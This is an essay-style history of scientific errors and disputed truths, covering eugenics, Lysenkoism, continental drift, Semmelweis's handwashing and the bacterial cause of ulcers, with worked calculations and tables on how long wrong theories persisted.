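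Researchers can test the explanation by removing the part of the therapy that is supposed to cure people. Per Høglend and colleagues in Oslo did this in a trial published in 2006. They gave 100 patients weekly psychodynamic therapy for a year. With half of the patients, the therapists avoided interpreting the patient's feelings towards the therapist, a technique analysts had long considered central to the treatment. On average, both groups improved equally. Patients with a long history of troubled relationships did better with the interpretations, so these may have helped some people, but the trial did not examine whether the interpretations were true.

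## Eugenics and Lysenkoism under ideology and state power

Unlike psychoanalysis, which won over American psychiatry without help from the law, eugenics and Lysenkoism both became state policy, but scientists endorsed them for different reasons. Many biologists in Britain and the United States freely accepted eugenics, which fit what people of their class already believed about the poor, and governments then used it against patients. In the Soviet Union, most geneticists knew that Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity was wrong, and the government persecuted them.

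### The inheritance of "feeblemindedness"

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's inherited qualities by influencing who has children. The English polymath Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. He had found that eminent men tended to have eminent relatives, and he attributed this to heredity, although such families also shared money, schooling and connections. His followers feared that people they considered inferior were having more children than everyone else.

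Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, which biologists rediscovered in 1900, seemed to make this fear precise. A recessive trait appears only in people who inherit the variant that causes it from both parents. People with one copy are carriers and don't show the trait. The American biologist Charles Davenport and the psychologist Henry Goddard claimed that "feeblemindedness" was a recessive trait. Doctors and officials used the word for anything from severe disability to poor schoolwork or conduct they disapproved of.

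Davenport's evidence came from family trees compiled at his Eugenics Record Office on Long Island, which opened in 1910 with money from the Harriman family. Allen describes the method in *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (2011). If two apparently normal parents had a feebleminded child, researchers assumed both were carriers and searched for ancestors they could classify as feebleminded. One fieldworker relied on neighbours' memories to describe a man who had died almost fifty years earlier as "a peculiar, silly old fellow". Researchers also treated anything that ran in families as genetic. Davenport published pedigrees for pellagra, a vitamin deficiency, and in 1919 attributed the love of the sea in naval families to a recessive gene.

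Leading scientists supported the eugenics movement. Reginald Punnett, Cambridge's professor of genetics, ended an early genetics textbook by arguing for eugenics. Ronald Fisher, a principal founder of modern statistics, was an active eugenicist from his student days. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) uses Fisher's career to reject the comforting view that eugenics was confined to cranks.

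Governments acted on the theory early. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and Britain's Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 let authorities confine "feeble-minded" people indefinitely. More than a dozen US states had passed sterilisation laws by the time the American eugenicist Popenoe (1918) wrote in a textbook preface that much of the programme was tentative and subject to experiment.

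In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. The state wanted to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in one of its institutions, claiming that she, her mother and her baby were all feebleminded. The evidence about the baby was a social worker's impression that she did not look quite normal. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The child later made her school's honour roll. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws, most of them after the ruling and about a third in California. Germany sterilised about 400,000 under a 1933 law.

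### Punnett's calculation

In 1917 Punnett worked out how quickly such a policy could succeed if feeblemindedness really was recessive. The mathematician G. H. Hardy helped him. Suppose that a fraction q of all copies of the gene are the harmful variant, and that people choose partners without regard to it. Then q² of the population have two copies and are affected, and 2q(1 − q) are carriers. If no affected person has children, only carriers pass the variant on, and they pass it to half of their children. Its frequency in the next generation is

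q(1 − q) / (1 − q²) = q / (1 + q)

and after n generations it is

q / (1 + nq)

If 1 person in 100 is affected, q is 0.1. For 1 in 1,000, q must fall to about 0.032, which takes 22 generations. Each further tenfold reduction takes longer:

| Affected at the start | Share of harmful copies in carriers | Generations to cut the number affected tenfold | Fall after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 22 | 17.4% |
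| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 68 | 6.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 216 | 2.0% |

The policy is slow because it misses most copies of the harmful gene, which are in people who look normal. As the condition becomes rarer, these carriers hold a larger share of the copies. Punnett started from an American estimate of 3 affected people in 1,000 and calculated that reaching 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years.

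Opponents of sterilisation quoted Punnett's figures for years, although he had concluded that eugenicists would have to find the carriers and restrict their reproduction as well.

### Fisher's reply

In 1924 Fisher answered Punnett with the same formula, but he calculated the reduction after each generation instead of the number of generations needed for a tenfold reduction. If 1 person in 100 is affected at the start, the number falls by 17.4% in one generation and by more than 40% in three. Fisher also argued that Punnett's assumptions were too pessimistic because feebleminded people tended to have children with one another. More of the harmful copies would then be in affected people, where sterilisation could remove them. His evidence for this pattern came from Goddard, whose research later scholars found to be full of confirmation bias and fabrication.

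Britain's Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article while it campaigned to legalise voluntary sterilisation. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) reports that the society's president, Bernard Mallet, also asked Fisher for a pamphlet that would be "technical and rather difficult to understand". He wanted to show doctors that genetics was more complicated than they assumed, and suggested including a formula or two.

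In July 1930 the society's leaders told *The Lancet* that sterilisation would reduce mental defect by 17% in a generation "even on the most unfavourable genetic and social assumptions". That was wrong, because the same formula gives only 10% if 3 people in 1,000 are affected, the estimate Punnett had used.

The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold had a better objection, based on the people he treated. He reported that only about 5% of certified "defectives" had parents who were also certified, so sterilising everyone certified could prevent at most about 5% of cases in the next generation. Under the assumptions behind Fisher's 17.4%, about 19% of affected people should have had an affected parent. Many affected parents may never have been certified, which would explain part of the gap. But such a gap would also appear if most cases were not due to a recessive gene, or if affected people had few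 children.

The society dropped the 17% figure within months. Its general secretary complained that Fisher now described it as an academic calculation meant only to correct misuse of Punnett's own. Parliament rejected the sterilisation bill in July 1931, by 167 votes to 89.

### Why the critics changed so little

Punnett's arithmetic was correct, but he assumed that feeblemindedness was a single inherited condition. Those who shared this assumption could respond to his result by looking for carriers, as he did, or by accepting a smaller gain, as Fisher did. The stronger criticisms were of the assumption itself, and some came very early. In 1913 David Heron, a eugenicist at Karl Pearson's laboratory in London, accused Davenport's group of collecting data with a bias towards Mendelism and presenting it with "extraordinary carelessness", and some of the ratios that the group said fitted Mendel's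 laws did not fit them.

American critics made similar points. Thomas Hunt Morgan, whose work on fruit flies had done most to establish that genes lie on chromosomes, wrote in 1925 that it was extravagant to claim a single gene for a condition nobody could define. He added that family trees could not separate heredity from the demoralising conditions these families lived in. Herbert Jennings, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins University, stressed that the same genes can produce very different results in different surroundings.

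Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office for Davenport, told Congress that southern and eastern Europeans had a greater inherited tendency to crime. Joseph Gilman, a professor at the University of Pittsburgh, found in 1924 that Laughlin had compared prison populations from 1921 with a census from 1910 and had not corrected for age or sex. Prisoners were mostly young men, and so were many recent immigrants. Congress severely restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe in 1924.

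Allen is therefore right that eugenics never had everyone's support, and that people did not need hindsight to see its faults. But several of the best critics were eugenicists who wanted better eugenics. Heron attacked Davenport because he feared that bad work would discredit the cause. Others kept quiet in public. In 1934, after Nazi officials had begun defining Jews by percentages of "blood", a member of Britain's Genetical Society proposed letting its committee comment on claims about heredity in the press. J. B. S. Haldane, the society's president, sympathised but thought that a protest would split the society and do more harm than good. The members rejected the proposal by ten votes to five.

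The policy also had supporters whose reasons did not depend on the genetics. Institutions were crowded and expensive, and sterilisation let them discharge patients without worrying that they would have children. When the British bill failed, the Eugenics Society stopped promising to eradicate mental defect and argued instead that poor people deserved the same access to sterilisation as the rich. In America, the Eugenics Record Office lost its funding at the end of 1939, after outside scientists judged its records almost useless, but states continued to sterilise people for decades.

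Better genetics eventually weakened the scientific case for eugenics. Lionel Penrose, a doctor who surveyed patients at an institution in Colchester, reported in 1938 that mental disability had many causes, both genetic and environmental. He also studied phenylketonuria, which really is recessive, as Davenport's theory required. Since the 1950s doctors have prevented most of the resulting brain damage with a special diet, so even a purely genetic cause did not make the disability inevitable. Penrose used statistical methods that Fisher had invented. But Fisher had used a more complicated account of heredity to defend eugenics, so Aylward and colleagues warn against assuming that progress in genetics always counted against it.

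### Vernalisation and the evidence from farms

Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, became famous for a technique that partly worked. Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs weeks of cold before it will flower, but a hard winter can kill it. Lysenko moistened and chilled the seeds, then sowed them in spring so the crop could ripen the same year. He called this vernalisation. Researchers in Russia, the United States and Germany had already studied the effect and had not found that it raised yields.

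Lysenko claimed that vernalisation would greatly increase harvests and that plants would pass the change on to their offspring. Geneticists already knew that the second claim was false. Seeds from vernalised winter wheat need chilling again, as anyone could check by sowing them unchilled in spring. The first claim needed careful field trials. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, report that in November 1929 several leading plant scientists called the technique promising but recommended thorough testing before farmers adopted it. In 1931 the government ordered farmers to use it immediately.

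Lysenko gathered much of his evidence by sending questionnaires to collective farms. Nobody made sure that the vernalised and ordinary crops had the same soil or sowing date, and a farm manager who reported that a government programme had failed might be accused of sabotage. Lysenko rejected statistics altogether. In 1936 the plant breeder Petr Konstantinov and two colleagues reported that several years of proper trials had found almost no average gain. By then it was clear that vernalisation took too much labour and could stop seeds from germinating.

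The authorities had reasons to prefer Lysenko's promises. Stalin had forced peasants into collective farms and seized their grain, and about six million people died after the crop failures of 1932 and 1933. Lysenko offered new crop varieties in two or three years, compared with the geneticists' four or five. He also came from the class that the party wanted to promote, and his belief that a changed environment could remake heredity agreed with Stalin's views.

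### Vavilov and the August 1948 session

Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had travelled to about 50 countries and built a unique collection of seeds for breeding better crops. He had also helped Lysenko in good faith when the government told him to. Lysenko blamed his failures on enemies and named Vavilov as one during Stalin's purges. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the 52 members of the agricultural academy that Vavilov had founded, and Lysenko became its president. In 1939 Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained to the prime minister that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. Police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943.

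Other biologists continued to teach genetics and criticise Lysenko. In 1947 Lysenko appealed to Stalin for help and promised 15,000 kg per hectare, about 20 times the usual yield, from a branching wheat that had already failed in earlier trials. Stalin personally went over the speech Lysenko was to give at the academy's next session.

About 700 people attended that session, which began on 31 July 1948. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. One of them pointed out that farmers had sown millions of hectares with varieties that geneticists had bred. At the end, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had examined his report and approved it. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four later. Only Joseph Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him.

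Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors. The historian of genetics Vladimir Strunnikov estimated that several thousand people lost their jobs or positions. Officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains, and at least three biologists killed themselves. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist who headed the Academy of Sciences, publicly endorsed Lysenko's ideas and wrote in his diary that "Everything is so sad and shameful". One of Vavilov's former students credited Lysenko's school for a wheat he had bred himself by genetic methods.

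In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, more than 300 scientists, including leading physicists from the nuclear programme, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but won the support of Nikita Khrushchev, the new Soviet leader. Lysenko's power ended only after the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. He lost the directorship of the Institute of Genetics in 1965, and biologists could teach genetics freely again.

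### Genetics outside the Soviet Union

Three weeks before the 1948 session, geneticists from many countries had met in Stockholm to review their progress. Within five years James Watson and Francis Crick had worked out the structure of DNA. Most Western biologists who wrote about Lysenko's theory rejected it, including some with strong communist sympathies. Hermann Muller, who had worked in the Soviet Union, resigned from its Academy of Sciences. Haldane, then a communist, avoided forceful criticism for a time but later left the party.

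Most of the Soviet Union's allies had to teach Lysenko's biology, although East German biologists largely ignored it. In Japan, many left-wing scientists took Lysenko seriously until the mid-1950s, even though no government forced them to. They disliked American influence, found the promised harvests attractive and did not fully know what had happened in Moscow. Their support resembled British and American support for eugenics more than Soviet support for Lysenko.

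Lysenkoism is weak evidence that experts misjudge theories, because most Soviet geneticists and agronomists recognized that it was wrong while it was still dangerous to say so. Eugenics is much stronger evidence, since its scientific supporters could have rejected it at little risk.

### Telling a free consensus from a forced one

Someone who cannot judge the science can still ask why the scientists agree. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker proposed that agreement is a sign of knowledge if nobody coerced it, the group is large, and its members share no other interest or bias that could explain it. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, replies that different biases can lead different people to the same mistake. He proposes three other conditions: the scientists must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms, several kinds of evidence must appear to support the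 same conclusion, and the group must be socially diverse.

An outsider in 1948 could easily have seen that the Soviet consensus was forced. Opinion changed in a single week, after a political body announced its decision, and defenders of genetics recanted without citing any new experiment. Scientists beyond Soviet control still disagreed. The authorities even published 200,000 copies of the proceedings. Before 1948 the signs were less obvious because journals still printed criticism, but an outsider could have noticed that Lysenko's critics were losing their posts or disappearing.

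Support for eugenics in Britain and America passes the test of being uncoerced. Its supporters were numerous, worked in many institutions, and ranged from conservatives such as Fisher to socialists such as Haldane. It does less well on Tucker's requirement that supporters share no other bias, because most came from the educated middle and upper classes, and the theory held that people like them should have more children and the poor fewer.

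Miller's conditions count more clearly against eugenics. Supporters did not agree on what "feeblemindedness" meant, and most of their evidence was family trees that could not separate heredity from upbringing. They also had to disregard contrary evidence that Heron and others had published. But an outsider could discover this only by reading the critics and following their arguments, which requires much of the expertise that Miller's conditions were supposed to replace.

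The requirement of social diversity has a different weakness. Almost every scientific community in the 1920s would have failed it, including Morgan's fruit-fly laboratory, whose main results were correct. Miller accepts that narrow groups have produced good theories but still considers their agreement less trustworthy. It seems more useful to ask whether the members share a stake in the conclusion. Social class had little bearing on how a professor mapped a fly's genes, but it strongly affected his judgment of whether poor people should have children.

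## Correct theories that experts rejected

A profession that is hard to persuade will reject some true theories along with the false ones. Three famous examples are continental drift, Ignaz Semmelweis's discovery that doctors carried childbed fever on their hands, and the finding that a bacterium causes most stomach and duodenal ulcers. Historians give the critics more credit than the popular stories do, in which one or two outsiders had the proof and the experts were too stubborn to look at it. Doctors in particular acted on the new evidence sooner than those stories suggest.

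### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass and since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and some rock formations continue from one to the other. Fossils of the same plants and reptiles occur in Africa, India and Australia. According to O'Hara's *Continental Drift* (2018), geologists had concluded as early as the 1870s that land once connected these places. Wegener added evidence about climate. Ancient glaciers had scratched the rocks of India and southern Africa, while Arctic coal contained plants from warm climates.

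Most geologists explained the matching fossils on separate continents by supposing that the land between the continents had sunk beneath the sea. But gravity measurements showed that continents consist of lighter rock floating on denser rock, an arrangement called isostasy, and a floating continent cannot simply sink. If the continents had once touched, they must have moved sideways. This was a good argument, and it did not depend on knowing what had moved them.

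Wegener's explanation of how continents move was much weaker. He thought they push through the ocean floor, driven by the tides and by a slight force from the Earth's rotation. The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too small and the ocean floor far too strong. Wegener also believed that longitude measurements showed Greenland moving away from Europe by tens of metres a year. The North Atlantic actually widens by about 2 cm a year, so his only direct measurement of drift was roughly a thousand times too large.

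Geologists proposed several mechanisms for continental drift soon after Wegener presented the theory. In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes therefore calls false the usual explanation that the theory was rejected because Wegener had no mechanism. Reginald Daly at Harvard suggested that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that radioactive heat melts this layer from time to time and lets the continents move. Arthur Holmes in Britain had the best idea. He argued that radioactive heat makes the rock beneath the crust circulate very slowly, carrying the continents along. In his account, the rock rises where continents split and sinks at the deep ocean trenches. Critics objected that earthquake waves travel through this rock as if it were rigid. Holmes replied that rock can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under a steady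 force.

Holmes was essentially right, and many geologists read his papers, but most American geologists still opposed continental drift. Oreskes traces their hostility to three older commitments. They thought a scientist should weigh several hypotheses at once, and Wegener seemed to have started with his conclusion. They were used to interpreting the past by the present, but if Wegener was right, the present arrangement of continents was only one of many. They had also predicted gravity across the United States very accurately by assuming that the crust floats at a uniform depth and varies only in density. This success made them too sure of the assumption, as had happened with Fresnel's ether. Drift contradicted it, because moving continents would have squeezed the crust and made it thicker in some places.

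American opinion on continental drift varied. The geologist Chester Longwell wrote in 1926 that the hypothesis promised to solve "certain troublesome enigmas", as Oreskes (2011) recounts in *Plate tectonics*. William Scott of Princeton called it "utter damned rot", according to The Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016). Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, disputes the common claim among historians that a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists turned Americans against drift, and argues that the papers given there were not good enough to justify rejecting it. In 1933 two American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, proposed that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. The idea became widely accepted, although the only evidence for these bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain.

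Oreskes explains the difference between countries convincingly, since Europeans had the same mechanisms to consider but were friendlier to drift. But nobody could observe Holmes's currents, and Jeffreys kept denying that the rock could flow. Pellegrini (2019) quotes other writers who blame the lack of both a convincing mechanism and a rigorous test of drift. That seems a fair description of the position outside America.

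A test became possible through the study of magnetism. Rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when it forms, and in the 1950s British geophysicists found that rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's currents and proposed that new ocean floor forms at ridges in mid-ocean and spreads out on both sides. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge, and independently Lawrence Morley in Canada, saw what this implied. The Earth's field reverses from time to time. If the floor moves away from a ridge at speed v, rock that formed during a reversal t years ago should now lie at a distance of

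d = v × t

on each side. The ocean floor should therefore have matching magnetic stripes on the two sides of a ridge, and their widths should be proportional to the times between reversals, which geologists had dated from lava on land. The last reversal was about 780,000 years ago, so at 4.5 cm a year its boundary should be about 35 km from the ridge.

Two journals rejected Morley's paper, but by 1966 ships' magnetic records had confirmed the prediction. In the South Pacific, the magnetic stripes on the two sides of the mid-ocean ridge were almost mirror images. No rival theory gave any reason to expect this, and by the early 1970s most geologists accepted plate tectonics, in which continents ride on moving plates that include the ocean floor.

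Jeffreys was right that continents cannot push through the ocean floor, but he wrongly concluded that they do not move. He opposed the theory until his death in 1989. A geologist in 1930 could reasonably have declined to accept drift. It is harder to defend how few Americans pursued it, since the fossil and glacial evidence needed an explanation and the alternative had no independent support.

### Semmelweis and the two Vienna clinics

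In the nineteenth century many women who gave birth in hospital died of childbed fever, an infection that usually starts in the womb and spreads to the blood. From 1840 Vienna's General Hospital trained doctors in one maternity clinic and midwives in another. The day and hour when a woman arrived determined which clinic admitted her. Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor, became assistant in the first clinic in 1846. In the middle of May 1847 he began requiring everyone there to wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining patients. His book of 1861, *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis Of Childbed Fever*, gives the numbers of births and deaths:

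| Period | First clinic (doctors) | Second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–46, before washing | 1,989 of 20,042 died (9.9%) | 691 of 17,791 died (3.9%) |
| 1847, washing from mid-May | 176 of 3,490 (5.0%) | 32 of 3,306 (1.0%) |
| 1848, washing all year | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

Mortality also fell in the second clinic, where staff did not yet wash in chlorine, so something else may have contributed to the fall in the first. Subtracting one fall from the other gives

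(9.9 − 1.3) − (3.9 − 1.3) = 6.0 percentage points

On this estimate, washing saved about 200 women in 1848 alone.

Semmelweis got the idea in March 1847, after a student's knife pricked his colleague Jakob Kolletschka during an autopsy and Kolletschka died. The damage to his body looked the same as in women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that "cadaverous particles" from the knife had killed Kolletschka, and that doctors and students, who did autopsies while midwives did not, were carrying the same particles to women in labour. He chose chlorine for washing hands because it removed the smell of corpses, which soap did not.

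Semmelweis soon had to extend the theory. In October 1847, staff examined a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb and then washed only with soap before examining twelve other women, eleven of whom died. He decided that decaying matter from living people was also dangerous, and after another outbreak he added that air could carry it.

His evidence had a weakness that the annual figures don't show. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the monthly rates. From November 1846 to March 1847, before anyone washed in chlorine, mortality in the first clinic dropped to 4.9%. It then rose to 18.3% in April. Semmelweis explained that another doctor, who rarely did autopsies, had held his post that winter, and that deaths rose when Semmelweis returned. This fits his theory very well, but he offered it only after seeing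 the figures. A commission of the medical faculty planned to compare deaths with the autopsy work of each assistant and student. That would have been an excellent test, but higher authorities stopped it.

The clinics' patients were also not quite comparable, because women who knew the first clinic's reputation tried to avoid it. In bad months the first clinic sent its sick patients to other wards, where their deaths did not count against it. Stang and colleagues calculate that raising the 1848 mortality to the 1846 level would have required about 360 hidden deaths in 1848, which they consider unrealistic. The benefit of washing therefore looks secure despite these problems.

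### What Semmelweis's critics rejected

Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus*, challenge the common belief that Vienna's doctors refused to wash their hands and that women began dying again once Semmelweis left in 1849. They checked the records of his successor, Carl Braun, who opposed Semmelweis's theory for the rest of his career. In almost five years, Braun's clinic had 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's rate, compared with 459 deaths in 1846 alone. Braun wrote that his staff continued to wash in chlorine, and he banned students who had touched a corpse from examining women that day. Carter had himself described Braun as careless about prevention in notes to his 1983 translation of Semmelweis's book.

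Braun objected to the claim that childbed fever has only one cause. He listed thirty possible causes, with infection from corpses at number 28. Semmelweis came to define childbed fever as a fever caused by absorbing decaying animal matter, so no case could count against his theory. To doctors who defined a disease by its symptoms, this looked like a verbal trick. Semmelweis was also wrong that decaying matter caused the disease. Bacteria cause it, and people with no decaying tissue can carry them. He also argued that overcrowding made no difference, but in the periods with reliable records, Stang and colleagues found more deaths when the clinics were fuller.

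Another objection concerned the statistics. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, translated an 1850 editorial from a Paris medical journal. The editorial accepted that deaths had fallen but not that washing was the reason, since epidemics of childbed fever were known for their "capricious and singular fluctuations". Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, made the same objection. It was a good objection when mortality had been low for only a few months, but much weaker once mortality had stayed below 5% every month for nearly two years.

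Others doubted the mechanism. Carl Levy in Copenhagen thought it improbable that enough matter could stay around a student's fingernails to kill anyone. Scholl (2012) explains in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* that the fall in deaths showed that washing worked, but not why. Chlorine on the doctor's hands might in principle have acted as a medicine. Semmelweis therefore put pus and similar fluids into the wombs of nine rabbits, which died with damage like that of childbed fever. His supporter Joseph Skoda thought that success in such experiments would make further statistics much less important. The obstetrician Friedrich Scanzoni replied that such large doses would obviously poison a rabbit. Scholl considers this a reasonable objection, and as far as anyone knows, there were no control animals.

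Semmelweis lectured in 1850 but did not publish a full account until his 1861 book, which left others to present his case, sometimes badly. The first notice, in December 1847, compared two unrepresentative periods and made handwashing appear to have cut mortality from 18% to 2.45%. But the delay cannot be the main reason experts rejected his theory, because Friedrich Wieger of Strasbourg published accurate annual figures in 1849, and the Paris editorial found those figures unconvincing.

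Doctors who already thought childbed fever was contagious were easier to persuade. Sinclair (1909) reports in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* that when a London medical society discussed Semmelweis's results in 1848, one member found the facts almost impossible to doubt but said that corpses were only one source of infection. Sinclair adds that teachers of midwifery in London, and Gustav Michaelis in Kiel, adopted hand washing at once.

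Scholars still disagree about how much blame the critics deserve. Uppsala University's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* (2025) describes a recent article arguing that doctors rejected Semmelweis because his idea did not fit accepted thinking, not because his evidence was weak. Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, replies to such accounts that Semmelweis reasoned less well than his admirers suppose. The two views are compatible if we judge the practice separately from the theory. His critics were right to doubt that decaying matter was the only cause of the disease. But hand-washing was cheap and almost harmless, and any hospital could have tried it for a few months without accepting the theory, so hospitals that did not try it made a much worse mistake than Braun did.

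### A bacterium in the stomach

For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, often with stress as a contributing cause. "No acid, no ulcer" had been a popular saying since 1910. The theory had good support. Surgeons could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that stimulates acid secretion, and from the 1970s drugs such as cimetidine healed most ulcers within weeks. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drug.

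In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. He and a young doctor, Barry Marshall, examined 100 patients and found the bacteria in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers and in most of those with stomach ulcers. They grew the organism, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, only after someone left the culture dishes in the incubator over the Easter holiday of 1982.

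The bacterium is so common that there was good reason to doubt it caused ulcers. About half the world's population carries it, according to *Managing dangerous liaisons*, and most carriers never get an ulcer. The case for focal infection had the same weakness. The bacteria might also have settled in damaged tissue after the ulcer formed. The popular version gives a weaker reason for the doubt. "Nobody believed them", as *Publish or perish* puts it, because everyone knew that bacteria could not survive in acid, but this bacterium survives by producing ammonia that neutralises the acid around it.

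Edward Rosenow, a champion of the focal infection theory, blamed ulcers on streptococci that spread from the mouth, but later researchers could not reproduce his results. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) suggests that this failure helped discredit the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Doctors had dropped the idea before the 1954 study that most accounts blame, in which the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, using an unsuitable stain, found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. Radomski and colleagues searched 162 papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study, and only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause.

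In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria. He had a mild illness with vomiting, and on the tenth day a biopsy showed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. A New Zealand doctor, Arthur Morris, later did the same. *Helicobacter pylori Infection and Upper Gastrointestinal Disorders* (Kate, Maroju and Ananthakrishnan, 2013) reports that both men developed gastritis and that the bacteria could be recovered from their stomachs. This was good evidence that the bacteria can infect and inflame a healthy stomach, rather than only moving into tissue that is already damaged. But neither man got an ulcer, and Marshall's inflammation had largely cleared by the fourteenth day, so his recovery was little evidence about the effect of antibiotics.

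Trials of antibiotics provided the missing evidence:

| Trial | Comparison | Duodenal ulcers that returned within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues, 1988 | Bacteria cleared or still present after treatment | 21% against 84% |
| Graham and colleagues, 1992 | Acid-reducing drug with or without antibacterial treatment | 12% against 95% |
| Hentschel and colleagues, 1993 | Acid-reducing drug with antibiotics or with placebo | 8% against 86% |

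The 1988 figures are less conclusive than they look, because patients whose bacteria disappeared may have differed from the others in ways that also helped them stay well. The later trials compared randomly assigned treatments. In the 1993 trial, all 104 patients took the same acid-reducing drug, so if acid alone were responsible, relapses should have been about equally common in both groups. After that trial, gastroenterologists who had doubted Marshall for ten years had little reason to keep doubting him.

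In February 1994, a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with *Helicobacter pylori*. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Ahmed (2005) writes in *23 years of the discovery of Helicobacter pylori* that the award surprised many people.

These dates do not fit the claim that doctors suppressed the idea. An Australian society turned down Marshall's abstract for its 1983 meeting, but *The Lancet* published his and Warren's letters that year and their full paper in 1984. Only ten years passed between the paper and the panel's recommendation, and the first trial with a year's follow-up took up several of those years. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, later told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot". Marshall was asking doctors to change their treatment before a trial supported the change, and most of them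 waited for one. Ordinary practice changed more slowly than expert opinion, and in 1995 most American ulcer patients were still taking acid-reducing drugs without antibiotics.

John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, has a better claim to have been suppressed. He treated thousands of ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, but journals refused his work and a disciplinary committee fined him. He was largely right, but his only evidence was that patients had improved, and he had no control group. Henry Cotton had offered the same kind of evidence for removing colons. The committee had a reason to arrange a trial, because without one it had no good way to tell whether Lykoudis's claim was more reliable than Cotton's.

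### Mechanism as a source of both errors

In all three cases, people rejected a true claim partly because they could not see how it could be true. Jeffreys knew of no force that could move a continent, Levy could not believe that traces of matter under a fingernail would kill, and gastroenterologists thought stomach acid would destroy any bacteria. The gastroenterologists were also trusting their own account of how the body works, as were two groups who accepted treatments that did not work: the surgeons who removed teeth to cure insanity and the cardiologists who suppressed extra heartbeats.

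A plausible mechanism is often weak evidence because clever people can think of one for many false ideas. Suppose doctors are considering 100 new treatments, of which 20 work. They can think of a plausible mechanism for 15 of these 20, but also for 40 of the 80 useless ones. If they adopt only the treatments with a plausible mechanism, they will adopt 40 useless ones and reject 5 good ones. If they instead use a trial that 90% of good treatments and 5% of useless ones pass, they will adopt 18 good treatments and 4 useless ones.

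Mechanism still matters. If only one in 1,000 ideas is true, about 50 false ideas will pass the same trial for each true one, and knowing how the body works is the main way to avoid testing so many hopeless ideas. A missing mechanism is therefore a good reason to ask for stronger evidence, but not to ignore that evidence when it arrives. Doctors could get stronger evidence by running a trial. Geologists in 1930 could not, and many of them treated the lack of a convincing mechanism as if it were evidence that the continents had not moved.

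## What ended the wrong theories

People usually explain the end of a wrong theory in one of four ways: a decisive test refutes it, somebody exposes a flaw in its reasoning, a better rival appears, or its supporters die. Most geologists had accepted plate tectonics by the early 1970s, about five years after ships' magnetic records confirmed its main prediction. The theory of focal infection lasted about thirty years after a controlled trial found no benefit from operations based on it.

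### How long the errors lasted

The dates in this table are approximate. Where experts rejected a correct theory, the count starts when someone proposed it.

| Wrong belief | Years held | Could anyone have tested it earlier? | What displaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms are vortices | 1867–1890 (23) | No, the mathematics was too hard | Lack of progress |
| Burning releases phlogiston | 1720s–1790 (70) | Not in Cavendish's version | Lavoisier's theory |
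| Heat is a fluid | 1780s–1850 (65) | Partly, from 1798 | Joule's measurements and Clausius's theory |
| Light needs an ether | 1818–1910 (90) | Only some versions of the idea | Einstein's theory |
| Hidden infections cause most chronic disease | 1912–1952 (40) | Yes, and doctors did so for mental illness by 1923 | Disappointing results over decades |
| One gene causes "feeblemindedness" | 1910–1938 (28) | Yes, with better family data | Better genetics, though the laws lasted longer |
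| Lysenko's methods raise harvests | 1931–1965 (34) | Yes, and agronomists did so by 1936 | The fall of his political protector |
| Lobotomy cures mental illness | 1936–1955 (19) | Yes | A new drug |
| Psychoanalysis explains mental illness (US psychiatry) | 1945–1980 (35) | In part | Drugs and a new diagnostic manual |
| Suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives | 1980s (under 10) | Yes, at great expense | A large trial |
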